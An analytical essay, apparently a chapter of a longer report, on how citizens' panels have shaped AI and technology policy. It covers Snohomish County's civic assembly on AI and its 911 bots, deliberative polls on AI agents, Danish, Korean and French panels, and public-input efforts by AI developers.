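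### Forty chosen, 29 finished

Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to addresses from voter and tax records. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. It drew 40 members from those who responded, to match the county's population.

Accounts differ on how many residents took part in the Snohomish County assembly. *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, by the National Civic League, which runs Civic Genius, reports that 40 residents started work on 2 May. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* gives the fullest count: the organizers chose 40 residents, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. The article had support from a procurement company whose chief executive addressed the assembly, so the article's praise for the event deserves some caution, but the company had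 no obvious reason to understate attendance.

The organizers had balanced the group of 40 members, and losing 11 could easily have upset that balance. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, or about $12.50 an hour, well below the state's minimum wage. The organizers also provided childcare.

### The AI already in use

After hearing from experts on the first weekend, members learned which AI tools the county already had. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* lists Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read license plates, Oracle's planning software and a speech system for training employees. One member asked why the group was there if the county was already using these tools.

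Another tool, Cora, surprised one group in particular because it assists 911 dispatchers. Cora takes notes during a call and suggests questions for the dispatcher to ask, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Members of the group worried that AI would eventually replace the dispatchers.

SNO911, the county's 911 agency, had already delegated far more on its non-emergency line. Its *Aurelian Primer* (2024) told police and fire services that an AI system would start taking these calls on 18 November 2024, because the number of them had risen 91% in five years. The system, Ava, comes from Aurelian, the Seattle company that also makes Cora. KIRO 7 reports that Ava has handled more than 220,000 calls, and that callers used to wait 10 to 15 minutes. Ava transfers emergencies to a dispatcher, and callers can ask for a person.

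On the second weekend, members acted out scenes in an exercise called "civic theatre". In one, a caller tried to report a heart attack to an AI operator that failed to recognize how serious it was. The facilitator wanted members to see other people's perspectives, and the scene probably helped them imagine a caller's fear, but it was one-sided preparation for a decision. The agency's director, Kurt Mills, says that people who call 911 want a human and that the agency wants that too, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. Scenes closer to the county's actual choice might have shown someone waiting 15 minutes to report a loud party because every dispatcher was busy, or Ava mistaking a violent argument for a noise complaint.

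One member, Hillary Moralez, told KNKX that "pretty much everybody hates AI calls". The group's recommendations would still let the county keep using them, as long as it tells callers they are talking to an AI.

### Five percent or fifteen?

In the most specific disagreement KNKX describes, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system whose error rate exceeds 15% in an audit. Some members preferred a limit closer to 5%.

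Either limit would be hard to apply across the county's systems, because the systems make different kinds of error. On Ava's 220,000 calls, a 15% limit would allow 33,000 errors and a 5% limit 11,000. That might be bearable if the errors were misspelled street names that someone later corrects, but even 5% would be a disaster if the errors were emergencies that the bot treated as noise complaints. A limit of one missed emergency in 20,000 calls would allow only 11.

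An auditor would also have to check enough cases. If she checks 100 and finds 10 errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%, so she can't be sure that the system fails the stricter limit or passes the looser one. With 100 errors in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to between 8% and 12%, and she can be sure of both.

In the end, more than 95% of members backed a recommendation on audits, which Barrett and Greene quote. Under it, the county would audit riskier systems on a different schedule from safer ones and record each system's accuracy, reliability, efficiency and transparency. The recommendation doesn't set a limit on errors.

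The assembly could have set a numerical limit without agreeing on a text. Suppose each of the 29 members writes down the highest acceptable rate for one particular kind of error, and 12 write 5%, nine write 10% and eight write 15%. A majority would prefer the middle answer, 10%, to either alternative, since 17 members would choose it over 5% and 21 would choose it over 15%. The county would then have a usable limit and a record of how far members disagreed about it.

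### What the organizers left out

Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and describes herself as "very against AI", wanted more time to discuss the environmental effects of data centers. She complained that the facilitators kept steering members back to the set question. Youngblood replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. Rhodes and a few others eventually wrote environmental proposals on their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add these to the report as an appendix.

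The facilitators had a reason to keep data centers out of the discussion, since a narrower question usually gets a more exact answer. But the county does have some control over data centers. The month the assembly finished, the council paused their development for at least six months, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*. Even without data centers, the question was still very broad, covering everything from license plate cameras to emails.

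Members also had no county employees to question, so they had to write rules for tools without meeting the people who used them every day. The speakers included professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. Nehring had suggested sending staff from the county's IT department, but the county executive kept them away to protect the assembly's independence. Staff might well have defended systems they had chosen, but members could have heard them alongside critics, much as the Danish panel watched economists argue with a sociologist.

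### One vote short

On the last day, members voted anonymously on more than 50 proposals. Each needed 80% support to become a full recommendation, and 35 succeeded. The report separately lists proposals with between 50% and 80% support as having "broad support".

One proposal would have set a fairly clear limit on delegation by saying that AI should help the county's employees but should not replace "an entire department or position class". It fell short with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, 23 said yes (79.3%), and the proposal needed 24 (82.8%). The 79% figure is further evidence that the number of voters was not 40, because 31 votes out of 40 would be 77.5% and 32 would be 80%.

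A single vote in a group this small is very weak evidence of what the public thinks. With 79% support among 29 people, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so another draw of members could easily have passed the proposal or defeated it by a wide margin. The 80% rule also favored the default, since the county remained free to replace whole departments even though nearly four in five members had voted against allowing it.

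Members also did not simply divide into supporters and opponents of AI. Rhodes herself argued that the county couldn't justify keeping every employee while paying for a system that did all their jobs. But the proposal, read literally, would have let the county replace nine clerks out of ten as long as one remained. Some members may have voted as if the rule were stricter than it was.

### What the recommendations would change

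Applying the recommendations to Ava shows how much each one settles:

| The county should... | Support | What this would mean for Ava |
|---|---|---|
| **Use AI only where it is the best solution** | 100% | Nothing, if officials think Ava is the best solution |
| **Tell residents immediately that they are dealing with AI** | Over 95% | Ava must identify itself at the start of each call |
| **Have an employee check any algorithm's outcome that harms a resident, and allow an appeal** | Over 95% | Someone must review a call that went badly, if anyone notices |
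| **Ensure that humans always make the final decision** | At least 80% | Unclear, because Ava itself judges whether a call is an emergency |
| **Not replace a whole department or type of job with AI** | 79% (fell short) | Nothing, while dispatchers still take the other calls |

The rule on harmful outcomes is well drafted because it specifies what triggers the check, who must carry it out, and what remedy the resident has. Like California's law on health insurance, it focuses human attention on decisions that go against someone. The employee could still approve the software's decisions without much thought, but an official would at least know what the rule requires.

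The rule on final decisions sounds stronger but settles less, because it can be read in two ways. When Ava treats a call as a noise complaint and nobody else listens, its judgment is final in practice. On a strict reading, the county would have to end an arrangement that has handled more than 220,000 calls. On a loose reading, the rule changes nothing, because a human made the final decision by choosing to install Ava. The 911 agency also has its own board, so the county council may not be able to impose either reading.

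The assembly proposed filling such gaps with a "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees. Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, said that the board should classify each system by risk and work out how to audit it. The board could then set the exact limits that the assembly didn't, and revise them as the systems change. But board members, who might not be chosen by lottery, would then make many of the decisions.

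Officials can also set general rules about human checks fairly easily without an assembly. Wasatch County, Utah, decided in July 2026 to require people to verify work done by AI, according to *Wasatch County sets artificial intelligence use guardrails* (Doerfler, 2026). The Snohomish assembly contributed more where it went into detail, as it did on appeals, or where it exposed a disagreement that officials would have to settle, as it did on error rates.

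Members were due to present their report to the council on 8 July. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) says the council then "recognized" their work. Mead had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed the recommendations away. The Herald had expected the council to say which proposals it would adopt, and why. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the notice for a 2 November event where Mead and Nehring were due to speak, describes the 35 recommendations but mentions no rule that the council has adopted.

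### What people would let an AI agent do

In November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online deliberative poll on AI agents that act for individual users. The lab worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, and 503 people from the United States and India took part. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, academics and non-profits checked the briefing for balance, and some of them also answered participants' questions. Participants then discussed the issues in small groups.

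Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. If an agent was to adapt to their culture, they wanted it to ask about their preferences instead of guessing from their location or language.

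These answers distinguish between kinds of task and degrees of delegation. For example, an agent could compare insurance policies and fill in the forms, but the user would have to approve the purchase. The categories are still broad, since paying a phone bill and moving a pension are both financial tasks. Neither summary includes percentages or the size of any shift in opinion, so a developer can't tell whether 55% or 95% of participants wanted final approval. The results also combine two countries, so Indians and Americans could have disagreed even where there was an overall majority.

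People seem to want this kind of control even without deliberating. Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a survey of more than a thousand people that fed into the forum. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes situations, even if that makes them slower. Among people who use AI for work every day, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes an error. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in an earlier forum, covering Turkey, Saudi Arabia, India, Nigeria and South Africa, liked the idea of agents but wanted control over them. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks alone if they couldn't see what the agents were doing.

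This agreement suggests that the preference is real and widely shared. But if a quick survey already shows that people want to give permission, a deliberative poll is most useful for finding out when they would no longer want to.

If an agent asks for approval too often, users may stop reading its requests carefully. Suppose that 1% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong. A user who gets five requests a day reads them carefully and misses one error in ten, so 0.005 errors a day get through. At 50 requests a day, she starts clicking without reading and misses seven errors in ten, so 0.35 get through, 70 times as many as before. A developer would need to know which actions people want to approve one by one and which they would rather cover with a standing rule, such as a spending limit.

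The lab planned another forum for later in 2026, with more companies and a wider range of questions. It would be a good place to ask about standing rules of this kind.

### When the question names the task

Two British citizens' juries held in 2019 show that a more specific question can produce more specific answers. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, organized them with a patient safety research center in Manchester. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry, each with 18 members and for five days. Sabine van der Veer and her colleagues later published the results.

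The jurors considered four tasks: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which people accused of minor offenses to offer rehabilitation. For each task they chose between three imaginary AI systems:

| System | Accuracy | Explanation of its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 75% | Full |
| **B** | 85% | Partial |
| **C** | 95% | None |

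System A would misdiagnose about 250 of every 1,000 patients with a suspected stroke, and system C about 50. Insisting on a full explanation would therefore lead to about 200 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Jurors favored accuracy over explanation for both medical tasks. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. They reasoned that an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time and help people find and correct a system's biases.

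The jurors' answers are much closer to what an official could use. A hospital would learn that the jurors were willing to give up explanations for better diagnoses, and an employer would learn not to assume the same about hiring. The jurors had about as much time as the Snohomish members, so time alone can't explain the difference. The Snohomish members had to write rules for everything the county might do with AI, starting from what Youngblood called "a blank page".

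The organizers of the British juries had to simplify a great deal to get such clear choices. They told jurors how accurate each system was, which a real hospital would have to establish for itself. In recruitment, it isn't clear what 95% accuracy means, because people disagree about who the best candidate is. Jurors also chose between three AI systems, so their votes don't show whether they would have preferred a human to decide.

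The trade-off is now dated, because language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, though the explanation may not reflect how they reached the answer. A jury today would need to consider both whether there is an explanation and whether it is true.

Limiting a panel to one sector may not make its answers precise enough. A 24-member citizens' jury in Ireland considered AI in health care, which includes booking appointments, writing up consultations and reading scans. A condition such as "a clinician must stay in charge" would require something different for each task. It might require a clinician to reread every scan, but surely not to check every appointment.

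### Conditions instead of bans

Panels seem more willing to set conditions than to rule out a task. The Snohomish assembly wanted disclosure and wanted humans to make the final decisions, and participants in the agents forum wanted to approve important actions. The Swiss assembly called for limits on autonomous decisions. Members of Norway's poll supported AI least for parole, but even there their average answer ended slightly in favor.

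Setting conditions instead of banning tasks is sensible because conditions go out of date more slowly than lists of banned tasks, and they suit tasks where AI helps some people and endangers others. Moralez arrived in Snohomish hoping to stop the county from using AI at all, but came to see how it could help with translation, a use that a ban would also have ended.

Some conditions are also stricter than they look. If humans really had to make every final decision in Snohomish, the county could no longer use AI at the highest degree of delegation for any task, however trivial. The condition doesn't mention any particular task, but it would be a broader ban than any in Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

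Other conditions are so vague that an official is unlikely ever to reject a system for failing them. One requires the system to be "the best solution", and it is hard to imagine a department reporting that the system it wants to buy is not. The disclosure rule is clearer, since a system fails it by not telling residents they are talking to an AI. All the members may have supported the "best solution" rule because each could interpret it in their own way. An 80% threshold encourages such wording, since removing a detail that some members dislike can win the last few votes.

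The organizers' questions also make bans less likely. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that members would consider how the county "should use AI to make services more effective and efficient". The companies' forum asked how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants could still answer that AI shouldn't be used for a particular task, but neither question prompted them to consider this. Moralez said she came to understand that stopping everything was "completely not an option", although the council had asked only for recommendations, and stopping everything could have been one of them.

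Panel members may set conditions on AI use because they prefer them, or only because no one offered them a ban. An organizer could find out which by putting both on the ballot. For each kind of call, a panel considering an emergency line could choose between no AI, a system that advises the dispatcher, a bot whose calls a person reviews, and a bot that acts alone. Members would then write conditions only for the options that won support. If most members chose no AI for medical calls and a bot acting alone for noise complaints, the agency would have a decision for each.

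## Have governments acted on what citizens' panels said?

An agency can ignore even a clear answer from a panel. Snohomish County's council has so far only "recognized" its assembly's report, and most other panels on AI are too recent to show much about how governments respond. Older panels on gene technology, nuclear power and climate give a better idea.

### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark has the longest record of citizens' panels on technology. Its parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to advise politicians and encourage public debate, and the Board held its first consensus conference the next year. Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, counts at least 22 such conferences by 2002.

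The Board organized the conferences so that politicians would notice them. According to Sclove, it chose subjects that parliament would soon have to consider, and invited perhaps 2,000 people at random or advertised in newspapers. It picked a panel of about 15 from the 100 to 200 who replied. The panel spent two weekends preparing questions and then met for four days in the parliament building. Experts spoke on the first day and faced cross-examination on the second, and the panel had written its report by the end of the third. On the last day, the experts could correct factual errors but not comment on the conclusions. The panel then presented its report to the national press.

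Some of the early conferences preceded policy changes that matched what their members wanted. After the first one, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament left genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research program. In 1989 a panel considered preserving food by irradiating it. Parliament then rejected this for everything except dry spices, and Denmark kept to that policy. Sclove also credits the conferences of the late 1980s with limits on genetic screening by employers and insurers.

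The decision on irradiation is a good model for a delegation rule because it combines a general ban with a named exception that an inspector can check. The panels also had some influence on industry. One panel's report deplored engineering animals to withstand industrial farming but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases. According to Sclove, the Danish biotechnology company Novo Nordisk re-evaluated its research strategy afterwards.

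But Sclove was arguing for similar panels in the United States, and his examples of legislation all come from the conferences' first few years. Horst and Irwin found it "very hard" to identify recommendations that had gone directly into public policy, despite the conferences' fame abroad. Hendriks reports that some conferences led to new or amended laws, while others had little or no direct effect.

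### What Danish politicians thought of them

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Simon Joss (1998) tried to measure the conferences' influence by asking the people they were meant to reach. He surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some of them at length and commissioned a poll of the public.

Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010) gives figures that appear to come from his survey. According to these figures, 75% of members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. Only 13% of those who knew about the conferences, or about 10% of all members, thought that they sometimes led to debates or initiatives in parliament, such as laws or guidelines.

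That last number is very low, given that starting a debate takes much less than passing a law. Yet Sclove reports that the members Joss interviewed generally appreciated the conferences, and that several pulled the reports down from their office shelves. A politician might well consult a report before voting without raising it in a debate, so the survey may have missed some of the conferences' influence.

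According to Sclove, about 35% of Danes were familiar with the process by 1995, even though each meeting involved only 15 people. The Board had helped by subsidizing more than 600 local debates on biotechnology. Joss concluded that participation is more likely to be effective where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. This is close to Lafont's view that panels should start public arguments rather than settle them.

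Timing was a persistent problem. According to Participedia, the Board's reports could arrive years before parliament considered an issue or a few months after it had decided. Timing would be even harder for a panel on AI, because a county can sign a contract for a bot in less time than it takes to recruit the panel's members.

### How the Board lost its public role

The Board survived an attempt to close it in 2002. A new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, had attacked a "tyranny of experts" in his New Year's speech, and his government put the Board on a list of expert committees to abolish, even though it was best known for letting ordinary people question experts. The Board kept its public role but lost some of its funding. Horst and Irwin reported in 2010 that its most recent consensus conference had taken place in 2005.

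The second attempt succeeded on 15 November 2011, when all the parties in parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a research fund, partly by ending the Board's grant. The Danish Ministry of Science, Innovation and Higher Education's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011), a draft of the bill to abolish the Board, puts the saving at about 10 million kroner a year, or roughly 3% of the increase. EPTA (2011), a network of similar bodies across Europe, protested within three days that the Board had a leading role in the field.

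The minister responsible, Morten Østergaard, said the parties were not criticizing the Board's work. In the Danish Ministry of Science, Innovation and Higher Education's *Svar på L 79* (2012), an answer to a parliamentary committee, he called the decision a necessary change of priorities. That may well be true, but after 25 years of the Board's advice, no party thought the Board worth keeping at that price.

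The Board became a private foundation in 2012 and now has to compete for work. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, it took the name Democracy X in 2024. EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant* describes the "citizen labs" that Democracy X is running from February to December 2026 on an AI assistant for Denmark's digital public services. Democracy X is asking people what they hope for and fear from the assistant and which principles should guide it. The project's description assumes that the public services will include the assistant, so members have little chance to say that they don't want one.

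Danish politicians, too, still use citizens' panels. EPTA's *Citizen's panel on animal welfare* reports that a broad majority of the parties agreed in 2024 to invite 36 citizens to make recommendations on that subject. But politicians now decide when to hold a panel and what it will discuss, whereas the Board could choose its own subjects, including ones the government would rather have avoided.

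### South Korea's two reactors

South Korea is the clearest case of a government following a panel. Moon Jae-in became president in May 2017 after promising to phase out nuclear power and stop work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were already about 30% complete, and the builder had reportedly spent $1.4 billion on them (Power Magazine's *Citizens' Jury Recommends Resuming Nuclear Construction in South Korea*). Moon's government appointed a committee to run a deliberative poll on whether to cancel them, and promised to respect the result. Construction stopped for three months in the meantime, and the builder expected the pause to cost about 100 billion won, or $88 million (World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

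The committee interviewed about 20,000 people by phone, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). It then chose 500 of them for the panel, balanced by age, sex and initial opinion of the reactors. The survey gave the committee the figures on public opinion that the organizers of the Swiss assembly on AI lacked.

According to Participedia, 478 people came to an orientation on 16 September. They later received a 70-page sourcebook, with two chapters by the committee and two in which the main organizations on each side made their case. They met for a final three days in October, and 471 people voted.

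The committee surveyed the members as they went along. In the table, the last column leaves out anyone who was undecided, as Jang and colleagues did when they compared the real panel with their simulations:

| | Finish the reactors | Stop for good | Undecided | Finish, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| **After studying the material** | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
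| **After the final session** | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |

Support for finishing the reactors rose by more than 20 percentage points, and support for stopping rose by almost 12. Most of the change came from undecided people making up their minds, and they split in nearly the same proportions as everyone else. A survey at the start that excluded the undecided would therefore have predicted the outcome quite well. The process did produce a panel in which almost everyone was willing to take a position after hearing both sides.

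Jung (2017), in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*, reported that 59.5% voted to finish the reactors when a last question required everyone to choose. The margin of error for 471 people is about 4 points, so the committee could be confident that a majority of the public would also have voted to finish them. The government accepted the result, and work resumed.

This is good evidence of influence, because the government committed itself before it knew the answer, which Aju Daily called a blow to the president's own policy. Moon may have been looking for a way out of an expensive campaign promise, but the three-month halt was also expensive, at 100 billion won.

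In answer to a separate question, 53% of the members said that South Korea should reduce its use of nuclear power. The government wanted this result and cited it when it went ahead with the rest of the phase-out. Critics objected that the committee's job was only to decide the fate of two reactors. A sponsor can follow a panel's answer to the main question and still use the panel's other answers selectively.

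The government's promise to follow the panel was easy to keep because the question had only two possible answers and the builder was a state-owned company that would do as the government decided. A county could make a similar promise about whether a bot may answer a particular kind of call alone, provided that it had not already signed a contract. Promising to follow a panel's advice on a topic as broad as "AI in public services" would be much harder.

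South Korea did not make the method routine. In 2020 it consulted 145 residents of Gyeongju about expanding the storage of spent fuel at the Wolseong nuclear plant. The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee* reports that 81.4% were in favor, and the government soon approved the expansion. But the existing storage was due to fill up by March 2022, so the government urgently needed a favorable result. In January 2026, an official said the government's decision on whether to build two new reactors would follow an analysis of public opinion surveys (The Asia Business Daily).

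### France's 149 proposals

President Emmanuel Macron made a broader promise to the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020 to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron said their proposals would go "without filter" to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly into regulations.

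The members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals. Within days of receiving them, President Macron rejected three: a speed limit of 110 kilometers per hour on motorways, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He promised to pursue the other 146. Many went into a climate law enacted in August 2021, but often in a weaker form.

The convention wanted, for example, to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours. The law was weaker. It set the limit at two and a half hours and made exceptions for connecting passengers, so at first it ended flights on only three routes. Someone counting the convention's successes could defensibly record this proposal as adopted, partly adopted or rejected.

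Reporterre, a French environmental news site, estimated in 2021 that the government had taken up about 10% of the convention's proposals unchanged (roughly 15), altered or weakened 37% (55) and rejected 53% (79). The government said it had put about 100 into effect, wholly or partly. The share adopted is therefore about 10% if only unchanged proposals count, 47% if those Reporterre classed as altered or weakened count too, and about 67% on the government's figures.

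All of these counts treat the proposals as equally important. A government could adopt 100 cheap measures, reject the five that would cut emissions most, and report a success rate of 95%. At their last meeting, in February 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had handled their proposals. They gave it 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to the emissions target, which had been their original task.

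Part of the trouble was that Macron had promised things a president cannot deliver alone. For example, he agreed to hold a referendum on adding the environment to the first article of the constitution, but both houses of parliament, which had made no such promise, first had to approve the same text. They could not agree on the wording, so the referendum never took place. The Korean government, by contrast, only had to let a company resume work to keep its promise.

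### How often governments adopt recommendations

The most widely quoted international figures come from a 2020 OECD study of more than 280 panels. It had information about what happened to the recommendations of only 55 panels. In 76% of those cases, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. In 36% they had carried out all of them, and in 11% none.

These figures are encouraging, but the missing cases could change them considerably. The 76% amounts to about 42 panels. If none of the panels without information had the same success, the true figure would be about 15%, and if all of them did, it would be about 95%. The true figure is probably below 76%, because organizers are more likely to track a panel's recommendations, and to publicize what happened to them, when the news is good. The OECD's figures also depend on someone's judgment of what counts as carrying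 out a recommendation, as in France.

Denmark's experience may not apply in other countries. Hendriks found little evidence that consensus conferences outside Denmark had changed policy. Universities, museums and campaign groups ran many of them and had no regular route to the people making the decision. Some took place after the government had decided. But the conferences sometimes started a public discussion or lent support to reforms already under way.

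### Why adoption does not prove influence

A government may adopt a recommendation because it already intended to do what the panel recommended. Suppose a county's panel makes 20 recommendations about AI, 10 of which the county had already planned to carry out. The county then adopts nine of those 10 and three of the others. Its overall adoption rate is 60%, but the rate is only 30% among the 10 it had not already planned.

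The panel may have had little influence even on those three. As Hendriks points out, panels compete with parties, expert committees and interest groups to advise governments, and when several of them recommend the same thing, it is hard to tell whose advice mattered. If the dispatchers' union is suing over the bot and the panel also wants limits on it, the county may add the limits because of the lawsuit.

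Evidence from Spain suggests that governments pick the proposals that suit them. "Cherry-picking participation" (Joan Font, Graham Smith and two colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from local participation schemes, not all of which chose participants by lot. A proposal was more likely to succeed if it was cheap, didn't challenge existing policy and had support inside the town hall. A higher-quality process also helped.

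Counting adopted recommendations can also understate a panel's influence. A panel might persuade a government to drop a bad plan or keep a good one it was about to abandon. It might also change how officials think about a problem, which could influence a different law years later. Horst and Irwin argue that Denmark's conferences mattered largely because they expressed a national ideal of ordinary people deciding together what is good for everyone. They may be right, but that would hardly satisfy participants who gave up several weekends to change a policy.

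Better evidence starts with a record of what the government intended before the panel met. The political scientists Julien Vrydagh and Didier Caluwaerts developed a method along these lines that compares a panel's recommendations with policy before and after the panel. Under this method, a recommendation that repeats existing policy doesn't count as a change, even if the government adopts it in full.

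Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion seems to have influenced the law. Few leading politicians supported abortion on request in early pregnancy before the assembly recommended allowing it in 2017. A parliamentary committee then agreed, and the law changed after a referendum in 2018. Campaigners had worked for reform for years, so the assembly was not the only cause. A panel's influence is also easier to infer when a law follows within months, as Taiwan's law on online advertising did in 2024, because other causes have less time to intervene.

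Officials could make it much easier to study whether panels influence government decisions. Before a panel reports, each council member could privately write down how they would vote on the main options, and an independent researcher could compare these notes with the later votes. A state with many counties buying similar software could also randomly choose which ones hold a panel before buying. If those counties then set stricter or more precise conditions than the others, the panels would be the most likely reason.

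### Does it help to make panels permanent?

Most panels disband as soon as they report, so nobody is left to follow up on their recommendations. Some governments have tried to fix this by creating standing bodies. The best known is in East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people. Since 2019, a permanent council of 24 citizens has chosen subjects for separate panels, whose members are drawn by lot. Politicians must discuss each panel's recommendations with its members and give reasons for any they reject. The council then tracks what happens to the rest.

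Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies is considering a permanent citizens' body of its own. A study by the Chamber (2026) concludes that East Belgium's arrangement shows that good design can have "tangible effects on public policy". It also finds that the impact of such bodies depends heavily on political commitment, and that Luxembourg could not simply copy any existing model.

Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021, and it can draft proposals for the city council to vote on. In July 2024 the council adopted the first of these "citizen bills", a set of 20 measures on homelessness. The assembly thus got a formal vote on a text its members had helped to write, which most panels don't get. The vote doesn't show how much the assembly changed the council's policy, since a left-wing city government might have adopted many of the measures anyway.

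It is therefore hard to say whether making panels permanent has given them more influence. Politicians in places that create standing bodies probably already like citizens' panels, and might have listened to temporary ones just as much. Denmark's experience also suggests that a permanent institution does not guarantee influence. The Board of Technology, a permanent organizer rather than a permanent panel, had its own act of parliament, public money and close contact with politicians, but its later conferences had little effect on policy, and parliament could still abolish it.

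In 2026 a University of Edinburgh report recommended that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. According to the university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, the recommendation came from a one-day event with 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. The organizers called it a stakeholder assembly, so it was closer to Washington State's task force than to a panel chosen by lot. The university also cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into the government's decisions about AI.

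A standing assembly would suit decisions about AI because it could revise its conditions as systems improve and check whether officials had applied the earlier ones. It could also respond faster because it would not have to recruit and train a new panel for every question.

But it would need support from Members of Parliament, and many are doubtful. Carnegie UK's *Parliamentarians' perspectives on deliberative democracy* (2026) surveyed 100 of them in September and October 2025. Only 28% thought deliberative methods could help solve entrenched problems, and 45% feared that bodies such as citizens' assemblies could duplicate their own work, according to Newswav's *More than a third of MPs polled would not take part*. Members of Northern Ireland's assembly were more hopeful, with 53% saying panels could help with entrenched problems, though only 33 members took part.

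These doubts make the terms of the assembly more important than its permanence. The government could promise in advance to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, with reasons, and to let the members return a year later to question the minister. Parliament could make the same promise for anything that needs a law, which would avoid Macron's mistake of making commitments for people who had not agreed to them. The government could still reject the assembly's advice, but a minister would have to explain why in public.

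## How a panel's decision could bind developers

A minister can promise to respond publicly to a panel, but the company whose model runs a county's bot has usually promised nothing, may be based abroad and can change the model overnight. A panel's conclusions could still influence developers in six ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. A company can consult people, train a model on their views or promise to follow them. A public buyer can write a panel's rule into a contract, a regulator can apply it, and a legislature or referendum can make it law.

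### A company consults people and then chooses

Meta has held deliberative forums with Stanford since 2022 and says the results "inform" its products and policies. The one change it cites followed the forum on virtual worlds, which had more than 6,000 participants. Meta added "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public spaces, to the tools it offers people who build worlds on its Horizon platform. One optional tool is a modest result for a forum of that size, but it is at least traceable to the forum.

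The forums on AI have had less visible influence. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that most participants in 2023 thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, provided that people knew about it. Meta later added memory to its chatbot, but its rivals did the same, so the forum may have made no difference. Meta's account of the 2025 forum on AI agents describes what participants wanted but does not commit the company to changing any product. Joelle Pineau, the chief AI officer of Cohere, another sponsor, told the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab that participants' views "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere saw them as confirming its existing priorities.

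These forums bind nobody. Participants can at most complain in public, and to do that they need to know what the company did with their advice. After the second forum on AI, Meta promised to publish more about this, and the lab planned calls to update people from every forum since 2022 (*Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*). Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, helps run the forums but wrote in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that voluntary experiments "aren't enough". The Collective Intelligence Project, a partner in the 2025 forum, pointed out in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that while everyone else debated these questions, companies were already deciding them in practice by deploying agents.

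### A company trains a model on public input

Developers can train a model to reflect the public's views. In 2023 Anthropic was training its models partly on a list of principles it called a constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles online and vote on one another's proposals. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with those in Anthropic's constitution.

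Anthropic then trained one small model on each list. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on all nine social dimensions that Anthropic tested, such as age and disability. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said the model's constitution included a principle about respecting disability rights taken from the public's list. In January 2026 it replaced the whole constitution without needing the participants' consent.

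For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge a chatbot's answers rather than write principles. Each person read between 5 and 20 requests and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. (If that figure compares answers two at a time, as seems likely, random guessing would score 50%.) Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

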